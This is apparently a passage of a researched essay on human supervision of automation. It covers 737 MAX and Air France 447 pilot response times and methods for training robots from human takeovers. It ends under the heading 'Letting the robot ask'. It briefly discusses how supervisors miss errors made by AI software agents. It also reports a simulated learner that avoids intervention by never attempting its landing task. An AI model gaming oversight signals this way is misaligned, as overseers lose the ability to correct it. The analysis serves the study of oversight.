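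The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how Boeing judged the risk of MCAS activating by mistake. Boeing moved the stabiliser in a simulator as MCAS would, and had pilots assess the result. It assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, trim against it immediately, and follow the memorised runaway procedure if it continued. It therefore classed the failure in normal flight as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". A major rating did not require a backup sensor, so the assumption that pilots would respond quickly helped to justify a design in which MCAS used one angle-of-attack sensor at a time and a single faulty sensor could activate it.

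The simulator test also left out the false angle reading that caused the failure. Such a reading would set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The simulator pilots felt only the stabiliser move, which pointed to a single procedure.

The House Transportation Committee quotes minutes of a 2016 meeting where Boeing staff discussed a falsely high angle-of-attack reading. They concluded that other systems, such as the stick shaker, would also react, that MCAS was small in comparison, and that Boeing did not need to redesign it. They treated the extra warnings as a reason to worry less about MCAS, although the same warnings would make it harder for a crew to notice what MCAS was doing.

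Boeing also had evidence that some pilots would be slow. In simulator sessions in 2012, one test pilot, working with a colleague, took about four seconds to deal with a stabiliser runaway during a tightening turn. Another took more than ten seconds to use the cutout switch and rated the outcome "catastrophic". An engineer then asked whether Boeing should assume that "not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough". Six internal documents from 2015 to 2018 repeated the ten-second result, and the committee found no sign that anyone had told the FAA.

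Two pilots are too few to show how common slow responses are. With one of the two slow, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% of pilots to about 99%. But the slow response shows that four seconds was not an upper limit, even for a test pilot in a simulator.

The committee also quotes the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators that examined the certification. The panel found no studies supporting the FAA's figures for how long pilots take to recognise and react to a fault, and noted that pilots in accidents may take much longer.

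### Three flights with the same fault

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. A different crew had met the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight and landed safely. On all three flights the left angle-of-attack sensor read much higher than the right, by about 20° on the Lion Air flights and 59° on the Ethiopian one. The stick shaker vibrated, the airspeed and altitude alerts came on, and MCAS began to push the nose down after the crew retracted the flaps.

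The crew that landed safely countered several of these movements before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain turned off the trim motor with the cutout switches. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost immediately, which supported his diagnosis. He switched it off again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. According to the NTSB, he told an engineer after landing about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a pressure warning light. The NTSB doesn't list the automatic trimming among the things he reported, so the most useful part of the diagnosis may not have reached the next crew.

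On flight 610, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew trimmed it back up each time but did not fully counter the last few activations. The NTSB does not record any use of the cutout switches. During development, Boeing had judged repeated activation to be no worse than a single one.

On the Ethiopian flight, the first automatic movement lasted nine seconds, and the captain began to trim against it roughly 12 seconds after it began. MCAS started again five seconds after he stopped trimming. The crew discussed the cutout switches, and apparently used them, only after that second movement. This was at least 17 seconds after the first movement began, not counting the time the captain spent trimming or the second movement itself. The FAA had already issued a directive that described the symptoms of a false angle reading and told pilots to use the cutout switches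 and leave them in the cutout position.

The pilots diagnosed the fault correctly, but the stabiliser was still out of position, so they had to keep pulling on the column to hold the aircraft level. About 32 seconds before impact they trimmed electrically twice, which suggests they had turned the motor back on. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again.

On all three flights the crew trimmed the nose up, so a researcher who timed only the first deliberate input would have recorded a sensible response each time. The last Lion Air crew kept making the right correction for minutes without dealing with the cause. Each correction relieved the symptom for a few seconds, which may have made the cause harder to see.

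The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots' responses. It recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to consider every alert a failure could set off, and develop validated ways to test assumptions about pilots. It also asked for diagnostic tools that direct crews to the most important action. The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019) reports that Indonesian investigators likewise found that the assumptions about pilots were wrong, though they followed industry guidelines. The investigators also found that the manuals and training had given pilots no guidance on MCAS.

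We can't separate those two explanations from three flights, because the crews had too many alarms and at least the two Lion Air crews also lacked a description of the system that was moving their stabiliser. The NTSB worked from preliminary accident reports, and its chairman stressed in an announcement that it had not analysed what the pilots did.

### Four minutes over the Atlantic

The stick shaker warned of a stall on the two crashed 737s because of a false reading, but Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, really was stalling. According to the final report of France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, the plane was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit.

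| Time since the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The flying pilot takes control and pulls the nose up. The stall warning sounds briefly, twice. |
| 11 s | The other pilot says that they have lost the speeds. |
| 13 to 20 s | He reads out the system's failure messages in a disorganised way. |
| 31 s | The left airspeed display is correct again, after 29 seconds of wrong readings. |
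| 44 s | The nose is down to about 6° and the angle of attack is under 5°. |
| 46 s | The stall warning starts again and keeps sounding. The flying pilot selects high thrust and pulls the nose up. |
| 1 min 32 s | The other pilot takes control, and the flying pilot takes it back almost at once. |
| 1 min 37 s | The captain returns. The aircraft is at about 35,000 ft and falling at about 10,000 ft a minute. The stall warning stops. |
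| 1 min 57 s | Both pilots say that they have no valid displays. |
| 2 min 12 s | The flying pilot pushes the nose down, and the stall warning returns. |
| 4 min 12 s | The ground-proximity warning sounds. |
| 4 min 23 s | The recording ends. |

All 228 people on board died. The crew named the first fault within 11 seconds. It had partly cleared by itself after half a minute, and at 44 seconds the aircraft was close to normal flight. By then the crew's own inputs were creating a second, more dangerous problem, a stall, in which the wing meets the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. The remedy is to push the nose down. None of the pilots' remarks that the BEA quotes in its timeline mentions a stall, although the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds.

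The stall warning may have misled them further. It stopped when the measured speeds became invalid, at an angle of attack above 40°, so it was silent while the stall was severe. When the flying pilot correctly pushed the nose down, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. A pilot who judged his actions by the alarm could easily have concluded that pushing down was a mistake.

Calling for help also took time. The other co-pilot began calling the captain 45 seconds after the disconnection, and the captain arrived 52 seconds after that. He then had less than three minutes to make sense of the situation, with unreliable displays and the most important alarm about to stop. A second supervisor who arrives without context is at least as far out of the loop as the first was.

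The BEA blamed the Air France 447 accident on both the lost airspeed readings and "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path", as quoted in AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012). According to the NTSB, the BEA also found that the sequence of failure messages did not help the crew to diagnose the blocked probes quickly or connect them with a procedure. Neither co-pilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* attributes this partly to training, and reports that neither had practised flying by hand at high altitude or with doubtful airspeed readings.

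The training records in the BEA's report on Air France 447 list a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed for both co-pilots in the 2008–2009 season, and the flying pilot seems to have done his in February 2009, four months before the accident. An exercise that a pilot knows is about airspeed tests whether he can carry out the procedure, but not whether he will recognise, at night and without notice, that he needs it.

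### What surprise does to a practised procedure

Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) tested that difference directly in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*. They distinguish startle, a physical reaction to something sudden and intense, from surprise, a mismatch between what happens and what a person expects. Startle may leave a pilot stressed for a while. Surprise takes mental effort to resolve, because the pilot has to replace one explanation of the situation with another before any learned procedure comes to mind.

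Twenty working airline pilots, with an average of about 7,000 flying hours, first practised recovering from unusual positions and stalls in a moving simulator. Each then faced the same stall twice, once expected and once as a surprise, and half faced the surprise first. Before the expected stall, the researchers told the pilots it would come when they passed a landmark. Before the surprise stall, they said the experiment had moved on to a study of motion illusions. They asked the pilots to rate their motion sickness on a scale beside the throttle, and the stall began while the pilots were looking at the scale.

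Pilots made their first control input after 2.02 seconds on average (SD 0.92) when they expected the stall, and after 4.12 seconds (SD 1.08) when they did not. Landman and colleagues also checked four parts of the recovery procedure:

| Step | Pilots who did it, stall expected | Pilots who did it, surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Disengaged the automatic throttle first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Began by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
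| Pushed down firmly and long enough | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the pitch trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Out of four steps, the average pilot completed 2.3 when expecting the stall and 1.0 when surprised. No pilot completed more steps when surprised.

The evidence for the doubled response time is weaker than the evidence for the missed steps. The surprised pilots had to look back at their displays before responding, and Landman and colleagues say this distraction probably affected the flight measurements. Their timing also starts when a simulated tailwind began to reduce the airspeed, which took five seconds, so the pilots may not have had a recognisable stall to react to at first. Looking away explains a late start better than it explains why ten more pilots failed to begin by pushing the nose down.

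Every pilot recovered safely, and they lost only about 186 ft more altitude on average when surprised. They had practised the recovery earlier in the same session, yet many missed steps even when they knew the stall was coming. Landman and colleagues acknowledge that fully trained pilots might resist surprise better. But the pilots in the experiment reported no more anxiety when surprised than when warned, which is unlikely in a stall at night over an ocean.

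If the surprised pilots' times followed a bell curve, a little over half of them would have taken more than four seconds to make a first input. The FAA presumes that pilots will have finished a procedure within four seconds. A stall and a runaway stabiliser are different emergencies, so the comparison doesn't test the FAA's figure, but it makes four seconds look optimistic for anyone not expecting trouble.

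Landman and colleagues recommend varying the type and timing of emergencies in training so that pilots practise recognising them. Landman told PsyPost (2018) that a study she was about to publish had compared predictable and variable simulator training and found that variety helped pilots deal with surprises. The result was reported without numbers, so it is only a promising sign.

### Hands remember longer than heads

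Bainbridge expected operators to lose both manual skill and knowledge as automation took over their work. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) found that pilots do not retain the two equally well. Sixteen airline pilots flew routine and abnormal flights in a Boeing 747-400 simulator while the researchers varied how much of the automation they could use, graded their flying and asked what they were thinking about.

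The Flight Safety Foundation says the researchers looked at three conditions: flying with the autopilot, flying by hand, and flying by hand from basic instrument readings without the flight director, a display that shows pilots how to steer. For the arrival and two other phases of flight, they counted the share of tasks in which a pilot made at least one significant error in speed, altitude or course. The Foundation also reports that instrument scanning and manual control remained strong, even among pilots who said they rarely practised. The pilots had more trouble with mental work, such as keeping track of where the aircraft was and diagnosing problems.

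Casner told Inside Science that hand-eye skills are learned by repetition, like riding a bike, and tend to last, while cognitive skill requires a person to stop and think about the situation and past experience. If he is right, the cognitive skill that a supervisor needs first when automation fails also fades faster than hand-eye skill.

The study compared conditions for only sixteen pilots in one set of sessions and did not follow them over years of automated flying. It can show which skills were weaker, but it gives only indirect evidence that automation had weakened them. Good manual control in ordinary manoeuvres also doesn't guarantee it in unusual ones. The flying pilot on Air France 447 moved his side-stick almost from stop to stop to control roll, much like Bainbridge's overshooting novice. He was flying by hand at high altitude, in a control mode with fewer automatic protections,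 which few pilots ever do. Drivers who had to steer with an altered steering ratio made the same kind of large corrections.

### Seconds, minutes and longer

The times differ in what they measure, so the table compares only their rough scale.

| Situation | What ended the timing | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers taking over, mostly after a request, in 129 studies | First input | 2.7 s on average |
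| Airline pilots, stall expected | First input | 2.0 s on average |
| Airline pilots, stall a surprise | First input | 4.1 s on average |
| Boeing test pilots, runaway stabiliser | Stopping the runaway | About 4 s and more than 10 s |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302 | Cutout switches | More than 17 s |
| Air France 447 | Recovery from the stall | Not reached, 3 min 37 s after the continuous warning began |
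| Lion Air 610 | Cutout switches | No recorded use in about 6 min |

Drivers and pilots both take a few seconds to make their first input. Most of the difference between them comes afterwards, when pilots have to find a response that deals with the cause. The accidents in the table are extreme cases, because investigators write long reports about crews that failed. Most crews whose airspeed readings or trim go wrong probably sort it out, as the first Lion Air crew did, without anyone timing them. The table therefore shows how long diagnosis can take but not how long it usually takes.

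Some of the driving results should hold in these settings. People respond sooner to a failure they expect. Landman's pilots were about two seconds faster when they expected one, and drivers are about one second faster on their second takeover in a session. Averages hide the slow responses that matter most, as Boeing's two test pilots illustrate. Just as some drivers looked at an obstacle and still hit it, one crew heard a stall warning for 54 seconds and did not act on it.

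Adding alarms helps a supervisor who hasn't noticed a problem, but it can slow down one who is trying to work out what the problem is. A sound and a symbol together speed up drivers' responses because both signals mean the same thing. On the 737 MAX, one faulty sensor triggered several alerts, but each seemed to indicate a separate problem and none identified the sensor.

Extra time lets a driver look around and manoeuvre, but it helps a supervisor who is diagnosing a fault only if new information keeps coming in or they can test their ideas, as the first Lion Air captain did with the cutout switches. Air France 447's crew had more than three minutes after the continuous stall warning began, and the warning became less informative during that time.

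Operators in a process plant may have several minutes to think, but the fault may have started long before the first alarm, as in Bainbridge's example of hidden drift. They then have to work out what is wrong and when it began, and the records from just before the alarm may not help.

Somebody who supervises several machines at once, such as a group of unmanned aircraft, has a further delay before diagnosis can start. If they look at each of *n* vehicles for *t* seconds in turn, a silent fault waits on average

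n × t ÷ 2

before they look at the right one. With six vehicles and 20 seconds for each, that is a minute. If diagnosing a fault in one vehicle then takes three minutes, nobody is watching the other five, and a second fault that begins halfway through waits at least another minute and a half. Diagnosis of one machine is a distracting secondary task for the supervision of the rest.

People who supervise software agents, which are AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks such as editing a company's code, may have an even longer delay. Nothing may look wrong until someone runs the code or notices that a file is gone. If an agent acts every ten seconds and its supervisor takes five minutes to notice and understand a mistake, the agent will take 30 more actions in that time, and some of them will build on the mistake. If the supervisor only reviews the finished work, the delay can be hours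 or days. That is harmless if they can undo everything, but serious if the agent has sent a payment.

Some agents ask a person to approve each action. Like a takeover request, an approval request signals when to decide, but it doesn't indicate that anything is wrong, because harmless actions need approval too. If only one action in hundreds is harmful, the person is probably more likely to miss it, just as observers of dashcam clips missed a larger share of hazards when hazards were rare.

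Interruption and approval rates do not measure how quickly people detect an agent's mistakes. A person who interrupts often may be catching errors or just changing their mind, and a 99% approval rate is excellent if 99% of the actions were sound but poor if only 90% were. Measuring detection time requires a known failure that starts at a known moment, which the researchers on Volvo's test track had. A researcher would have to plant errors in an agent's work, record when the first evidence of each one appeared on the supervisor's screen, time how long the supervisor took to object, and count the errors the supervisor missed.

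## What takeovers can tell a system that learns from them

Some machines learn from the people who supervise them. A person watches a robot or an automated car, takes control when it does badly, corrects the problem and hands control back. Developers call this human-gated learning because the person decides when control changes hands. The system in training, called the learner, treats a takeover as a sign that it acted badly, the absence of one as a sign that it acted acceptably, and the person's correction as an example to follow.

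Those interpretations depend on supervisors noticing every error at once and then acting well. But supervisors notice some errors late, miss others and often handle the machine badly just after taking over. They also take over for reasons unrelated to errors.

### Good enough, bad and copy this

The simplest way to train a robot by example is to record a person doing the task and have the robot copy their actions. But the robot makes small mistakes that lead to situations the person never got into, where it has nothing to copy, and the mistakes grow. DAgger, an influential method from 2011, deals with this by having an expert give the right action for every situation the robot reaches, which is a lot of work. In HG-DAgger, from 2019, the expert takes over when necessary, and the robot trains on the corrections.

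*Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) also uses the timing of takeovers. In its model, the person regards some actions in some situations as good enough. They leave the robot alone while it keeps to those, even if they would have acted differently, and take over to bring it back as soon as it does anything else.

The learner has a function Q(s, a) that estimates the cost of taking action a in situation s, and it always picks the cheapest action. With B as the limit of what is good enough, each step of the recording gives a constraint:

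| What the person did | Constraint on the learner |
|---|---|
| Let the step pass | Q(s, a) ≤ B |
| Took over shortly afterwards | Q(s, a) > B |
| Acted during the correction | Q(s, person's action) < Q(s, any other action) |

The learner usually can't satisfy every constraint, so training penalises each violation in proportion to its size. If B is 0 and the learner assigns a cost of 0.4 to a step the person let pass, the penalty is 0.4. A separate weight balances copying the corrections against learning from the timing.

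Spencer and colleagues proved that a learner trained only on corrections can become good at recovering from trouble but remain arbitrarily bad at avoiding it. They tested this on a tenth-scale car that had to turn right at a sharp corner without hitting anything. A learner that only copied demonstrations did not manage this reliably within 1,680 steps of driving. One that copied corrections managed it after 560 steps, with the person in control for 223. One that also used the timing of the corrections needed 1,120 steps, with the person in control for 311, but drove more smoothly. Its jerkiness score was 0.0135, compared with 0.0217 for copying corrections and 0.0114 for the human driver.

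So the timing improved the driving but slowed the learning, at least on that corner. In simulation, with a computer as the expert, Spencer's method learned from the fewest samples. The researchers had also told the expert to intervene as consistently as possible, which few supervisors would manage for long.

### How far back does the error go?

Suppose a learner records 20 frames a second and the person takes over 2.5 seconds after an error begins. If the learner marks only the moment of takeover as bad, it marks 50 frames of the error as acceptable. Those frames show the start of the error, which the learner most needs to avoid.

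A common fix is to mark a fixed window before each takeover as bad. Spencer and colleagues marked the last 15 steps, basing that number on how far ahead the car planned, and noted that the expert usually reacted in much less time than that. By their account, a few hundred steps of expert control took about a minute, so 15 steps lasted around three seconds. That's plenty of time for a skilled person watching a small car go round a corner. In the pooled driving studies, people took 2.7 seconds on average to take over, mostly with an alarm.

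A fixed window is wrong in different directions for different errors. The drivers that Mole and colleagues tested took over sooner when the steering failed sharply than when it failed gently. Here is what a 2.5-second window, or 50 frames, would do with their average takeover times:

| Time until the car would leave its lane | Average takeover time | Bad frames before takeover | Good frames marked bad | Bad frames marked acceptable |
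|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 s | 1.1 s | 22 | 28 | 0 |
| 4.7 s | 2.7 s | 54 | 0 | 4 |
| 7.1 s | 4.2 s | 84 | 0 | 34 |
| 9.6 s | 5.8 s | 116 | 0 | 66 |

A learner trained this way would misjudge gentle drift in particular, because more than half of it would count as acceptable. A longer window would cover the drift but would also label several seconds of good steering before each sharp failure as bad. Nobody has trained a learner on data from Mole's drivers, so this is a prediction from their reaction times.

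A second approach replaces the window with a distribution of delays. Knox and Stone did this in 2009 with TAMER, in which a person praises or criticizes an agent as it works and the agent learns to predict that feedback. Because people respond late, TAMER can divide the credit for each response among the preceding moments, according to how likely the person was to be responding to each one.

With takeovers, the error usually continues until the person acts, so the useful quantity is slightly different. A frame *t* seconds before the takeover was bad if the delay was longer than *t*. The distribution fitted earlier to Körber's drivers in dense traffic, whose median takeover time was 3.3 seconds, gives these chances:

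| Time before takeover | Chance that the frame was already bad |
|---|---|
| 1 s | almost 100% |
| 2 s | 94% |
| 3 s | 63% |
| 4 s | 29% |
| 5 s | 11% |
| 6 s | 4% |

The learner can then give each frame a partial label, so an uncertain frame has less influence than a certain one. Partial labels are better than a sharp cut-off, but they have the same weakness if the developer uses one distribution of delays for everything. Körber's drivers were responding to an alarm. Without one, the delays would be longer and more varied, and would still depend on how obvious the error was.

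### Asking supervisors how late they were

Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, use a third approach, in which the supervisor reports roughly how late each takeover was. They assume that the supervisor privately scores how bad each action is, adds up the scores over a recent window (30 steps, in their example), and takes over when the total passes a threshold α. This threshold is higher for a distracted supervisor than for a focused one.

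This resembles the evidence accumulation models of braking, without the noise, and it reproduces the pattern in Mole's data. If the threshold is 3 and each step of an error adds 1 to the total, the expert takes over after about three steps. At 0.15 a step, the expert takes over after about 20. At 0.05 a step, 30 steps add up to only 1.5, so the expert never takes over.

After a takeover, the expert picks one of four levels:

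| α | What the expert reports |
|---|---|
| 1 | The agent made a minor mistake |
| 2 | It made a significant one, such as an error that would cause a crash within 10 steps |
| 3 | It was in a critical state and needed immediate help |
| 4 | It had crashed, or the expert was too late to save it |

The learner uses these levels to compare stretches of driving. A stretch that ended in a takeover at level 3 must have had a cost above 3. A stretch without a takeover, with the threshold at level 1, must have had a cost below 1, so the first was worse. But the learner can't rank a stretch that ended in a takeover at level 1 against an uninterrupted stretch with the threshold at level 3, because the first had a cost above 1 and the second had a cost below 3, so either could be higher.

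From many such pairs, the learner fits a cost for every action, using a standard model of paired comparisons:

P(stretch 1 was worse) = e^(cost 1) ÷ (e^(cost 1) + e^(cost 2))

If two stretches have total costs of 3 and 1, the model gives an 88% chance that the first was worse. An action gets a high cost if it appears more often in the worse stretches than in the better ones, so no one has to label which frame was at fault. The learner then trains to avoid high-cost actions everywhere and to copy the expert wherever the expert was in control.

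Human experts supervised the learner in a simple two-dimensional driving simulator. In the table, a run fails if the car crashes, leaves the road or drives on the wrong side. In the last column, a fixed window before each takeover is marked as bad, following Spencer and colleagues.

| | Zhu's method | Copying corrections (HG-DAgger) | Fixed window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, distance (simulator units) | 928 | 510 | 130 |
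| Motorway, runs that failed | 34% | 85% | 100% |
| Roundabout, completed | 72% | 61% | 61% |
| Roundabout, runs that failed | 24% | 36% | 30% |
| Left turn at a junction, completed | 51% | 52% | 48% |
| Left turn at a junction, runs that failed | 40% | 45% | 44% |

The advantage is large on the motorway, moderate at the roundabout and small at the junction, where the failure rates differ by about one standard deviation. The motorway learner also had the most takeovers to learn from, over 2,200, compared with about 800 at the roundabout and 1,000 at the junction. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the experts' reports with cruder labels, the motorway failure rate rose from 34% to 58%.

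They tried windows of 5 and 30 steps for the fixed-window method. Marking all 30 steps as bad worked poorly, and so did marking everything outside the 5 steps as good. In the end they marked only the steps outside the 30-step window as good. That fits the problem in the table of steering failures, since a long window mixes good and bad frames and a short one leaves bad frames out. But the 100% failure rate on the motorway seems too high for the window alone to explain, since the same method did reasonably well at the roundabout.

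The cleanest evidence that late takeovers harm learning comes from a separate test with a simulated walking figure. Zhu and colleagues trained HG-DAgger on three datasets of equal size that differed in how long the expert waited before taking over. The average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones. The walking figure was too hard for people to control, so a program played the expert and applied the takeover threshold exactly.

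I would want two things settled before trusting the method with ordinary supervisors.

Supervisors have to judge afterwards how late they were, and nobody checked whether their judgments are accurate. The researchers also staged some of the lateness by giving each expert a target threshold and raising it as the learner improved, to imitate growing trust. They report that experts also reacted late without trying to. The four levels mix lateness with danger, so an expert who responds within half a second to a car that cuts in might still report level 3.

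The error may not have a clear starting frame. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people supervise a simulated robot arm on three tasks and recorded about 200,000 steps. The researchers compared each robot action with the best available one, using a separately trained estimate of how close each situation was to success. The robot's actions when people took over were about as good as its actions at other times, but its progress had levelled off or gone backwards before the takeovers.

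A model based on stalled progress caught 61% of the human interventions in data it had not seen, compared with 45% for a model based on bad individual actions. It was still a poor predictor, since only 17.5% of the moments it flagged were real interventions. Participants had also been instructed to step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress, so the result may partly reflect that instruction. It still supports judging a stretch of behaviour rather than blaming the last action, and it suggests that a robot arm that makes little progress for ten seconds may provoke a takeover without making an identifiable mistake.

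### What silence is worth

A late takeover still leaves a record of the error. When a supervisor misses an error completely, the learning system stores it as acceptable, and nothing in the data distinguishes it from correct operation.

Bayes' rule shows how often this happens. Divide the supervised time into short segments, and suppose that the learner makes an error in 5% of them. The supervisor takes over in 90% of the segments with an error and, by mistake, in 2% of the others. The chance that a segment without a takeover contained an error is

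P(error | silence) = (0.05 × 0.10) ÷ (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.98) = 0.005 ÷ 0.936 = 0.5%

Hit rates tend to fall during a watch. If this one falls to 60%,

P(error | silence) = (0.05 × 0.40) ÷ (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.98) = 0.020 ÷ 0.951 = 2.1%

In 10,000 segments, that means:

| | Hit rate 90% | Hit rate 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that led to a takeover | 450 | 300 |
| Errors stored as acceptable | 50 | 200 |
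| Good segments stored as acceptable | 9,310 | 9,310 |
| Good segments stored as bad | 190 | 190 |
| Chance that a takeover marks a real error | 70% | 61% |

The chance of a hidden error is only 2.1% mostly because errors were rare to begin with. The learner is more affected by the 200 of 500 errors that it stores as acceptable. If it makes the same error many times, it gets about six "bad" labels for every four "acceptable" ones, and may still learn to avoid it. If the hit rate for that error were 30%, most of its labels would be wrong.

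Supervisors probably don't miss all errors equally. They could catch 60% of errors overall but 90% of the obvious ones and only 30% of the subtle ones. The learner would then drop the obvious errors and keep the subtle ones, leaving its supervisors with the errors they are worst at noticing. Errors would also become rarer overall, and people miss a larger share of hazards when hazards are rare. This reasoning combines laboratory findings about watching with simple arithmetic, and no experiment described here has followed a learner and its supervisors through the whole process.

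A developer could at least give silence less weight when the supervisor is less likely to notice an error. The odds of an error are 5 to 95 before considering what the supervisor did. With a hit rate of 90%, silence multiplies those odds by 0.10 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.1. With a hit rate of 60%, it multiplies them by about 0.4, so silence is much weaker evidence. If nobody is watching, the factor is 1 and silence provides no evidence. A system that learned from the operator in the Tempe crash should have discarded the periods when she was looking down. A camera could identify those periods, but not the times when a supervisor looks at a hazard without reacting to it.

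Even when a supervisor is perfect, the absence of takeovers doesn't show that the system is doing its task. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) describe a simulated spacecraft that has to land, and a supervisor that stops it whenever it comes down too fast near the ground. A learner that only tries to avoid being stopped can either land gently or never go near the ground, and in their experiment it stayed away.

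They propose keeping the learner close to what it could already do. It tries to maximise

−(takeovers) − ω × (departure from its original behaviour)

where ω sets how strongly the original behaviour holds it back. If the original behaviour was a rough attempt at landing, the learner ends up with a landing that avoids takeovers. With this change, the spacecraft landed.

Pronovost and colleagues also tested worse supervisors, delaying every intervention by a fixed number of steps in some tests and adding missed and false interventions at random in others. Their method still worked in all of these tests, while the method that only avoids takeovers got worse with delay. The supervisors were all programs, and random misses are probably easier to handle than human ones. In the paper's basic model, the program decides independently at each step whether to intervene. If it fails to respond 40% of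 the time, the chance that it ignores a lasting error for ten steps in a row is 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.01%. A person whose mind has wandered can easily ignore an error for ten frames, or half a second.

The method also needs a useful starting point. Pronovost and colleagues applied their method to a learner that had trained only on takeovers and already succeeded almost half the time. This made no meaningful difference, because the learner's original behaviour contained no information beyond what the takeovers had supplied.

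### Corrections from a bad position

A correction shows what a person did after the learner had got into trouble. In the lorry example, a driver who starts braking 40 m behind the lorry needs to decelerate at only 1.25 m/s², while one who starts with 10 m left needs 5 m/s². A learner should copy the hard braking at 10 m, but if it is trained only on late corrections, it never gets an example of gentle braking at 40 m. It may also brake hard in situations that merely look similar.

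Hasty takeovers also introduce errors. Drivers' steering can take more than half a minute to settle after a handover, so someone who takes over a car for five seconds may contribute only unsettled driving. This is an inference from driving studies that did not train any learner. Spencer's jerky model car is the closest thing to a direct test, and it supports the inference, because the learner that copied only corrections drove least like the person who made them.

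The robot-arm data provide the best measurement of how good corrections are. Teegavarapu and colleagues scored each action by the number of steps needed to finish the task after it, divided by the number needed after the best possible action. A perfect action scores 1, and worse actions score higher. Ordinary demonstrations averaged 1.91 and corrections averaged 3.16. They also scored whole corrections by the progress made per step, and 30.1% of them left the robot further from success. Depending on the participant, the person's action was better than the one the robot would have taken in 52% to 70% of cases, so the robot's own choice was at least as good in the other 30% to 48%.

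These figures probably make people look somewhat worse than they were. The scores come from a trained program's estimate of the quickest way to finish, so a person who picks up an object from the other side may do the job well but score poorly. The participants also steered with a small hand controller. But they were under much less time pressure than a driver, so haste can't be the main reason their corrections scored worse than demonstrations.

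Researchers disagree about how to use takeover data. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) gives corrections extra weight, on the view that people step in at the difficult points of a task, such as fitting a part into a narrow opening, and so show where the difficulty is and how to get past it. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, assume that human actions are optimal. Their learner gives the person's action a value of +1 and the action it replaced −1, and also copies the person directly. Steps without a takeover have no label, so the learner estimates their value from what happened next. With this method, they trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled one from scratch within 15 minutes each.

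That result is impressive, and assuming the supervisor's correction is right may be accurate enough for tasks like following a person or stopping before an obstacle. The robots made a decision every 0.2 seconds while somebody stood by to intervene. A supervisor who took over three seconds late would have let about 15 decisions pass, and the learner would have given a negative value only to the actions the supervisor replaced, not to those 15.

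Teegavarapu and colleagues treat corrections as hints. Their learner gets a small bonus for each step of a correction, which encourages it to explore in that direction, and a mild push to copy the person. As takeovers become rare, the bonus loses influence and the learner relies on whether it completes the task.

A learner normally values a step partly by what it leads to, so the bonus for being corrected would also make the mistakes that led to the correction look valuable. The researchers avoid this by keeping two estimates of value. The estimate that includes the bonus guides the robot's choices, but the learner judges what later steps are worth using only the estimate without it. In simulation, performance fell as the bonus grew if they merged the two estimates, and stayed stable if they kept them apart.

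They compared their method on a real two-armed robot with one that used the same corrections without the bonus. Their method put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 attempts, while the other never did. It also poured coffee beans from a test tube in seven of ten attempts, against three of ten, a difference that could easily be chance. People spent less time in control with the new method on both tasks. Each result seems to come from a single training run, so the backpack result is stronger evidence that one trained robot was better than another than that the method was better.

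How much a correction should count depends on what the learner would use it for. It should count almost fully in an emergency that the learner still gets into, since even a clumsy stop is better than a crash. It should count less if the person had only just taken control, if it left the machine no better off, or if the learner already has another way of doing the job that works. Spencer's method can allow for a person having just taken control, because a developer can mark the opening part of a correction as bad. Spencer's team left that option off for their skilled expert. The driving studies suggest turning it on for a driver who had been reading a magazine, but how many seconds to discount is a guess until someone tests it.

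### Taking over for another reason

Drivers often take over because they want to do something the car can't. Planned manoeuvres like these made up 60% of the takeovers in Wang and Zhou's recordings. A system that treats a takeover for a planned turn as a correction will mark several seconds of good lane keeping as bad.

In the Bayes example, with a hit rate of 60%, there were 490 takeovers in 10,000 segments, and 300 of them marked real errors. If those 490 were only 40% of all takeovers, the total would be 1,225, and the chance that a takeover marked an error would fall from 61% to 24%. The developer would have to sort the takeovers before using them. An indicator light or a planned route would identify many of the turns, but other takeovers would be hard to classify, as they were for Wang and Zhou's reviewers.

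People also consider whether an error is worth correcting. In *MILE* (2025), the chance of a takeover depends on the effort involved, how bad the outcome could be and what the person expects the robot to do. Someone may let a robot fumble with an unbreakable object but step in at once if it is holding a glass jar, even if its movements are the same. If the learner's data don't show that the jar is fragile, the two responses look contradictory.

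A supervisor who has come to trust the machine through experience waits longer for it to recover, so takeovers can become rarer even if the machine hasn't improved. A developer who measures progress by counting takeovers can't tell whether the machine has improved or the supervisor has become more trusting. Testing the machine on fixed situations without a supervisor would separate the two effects.

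### Letting the robot ask

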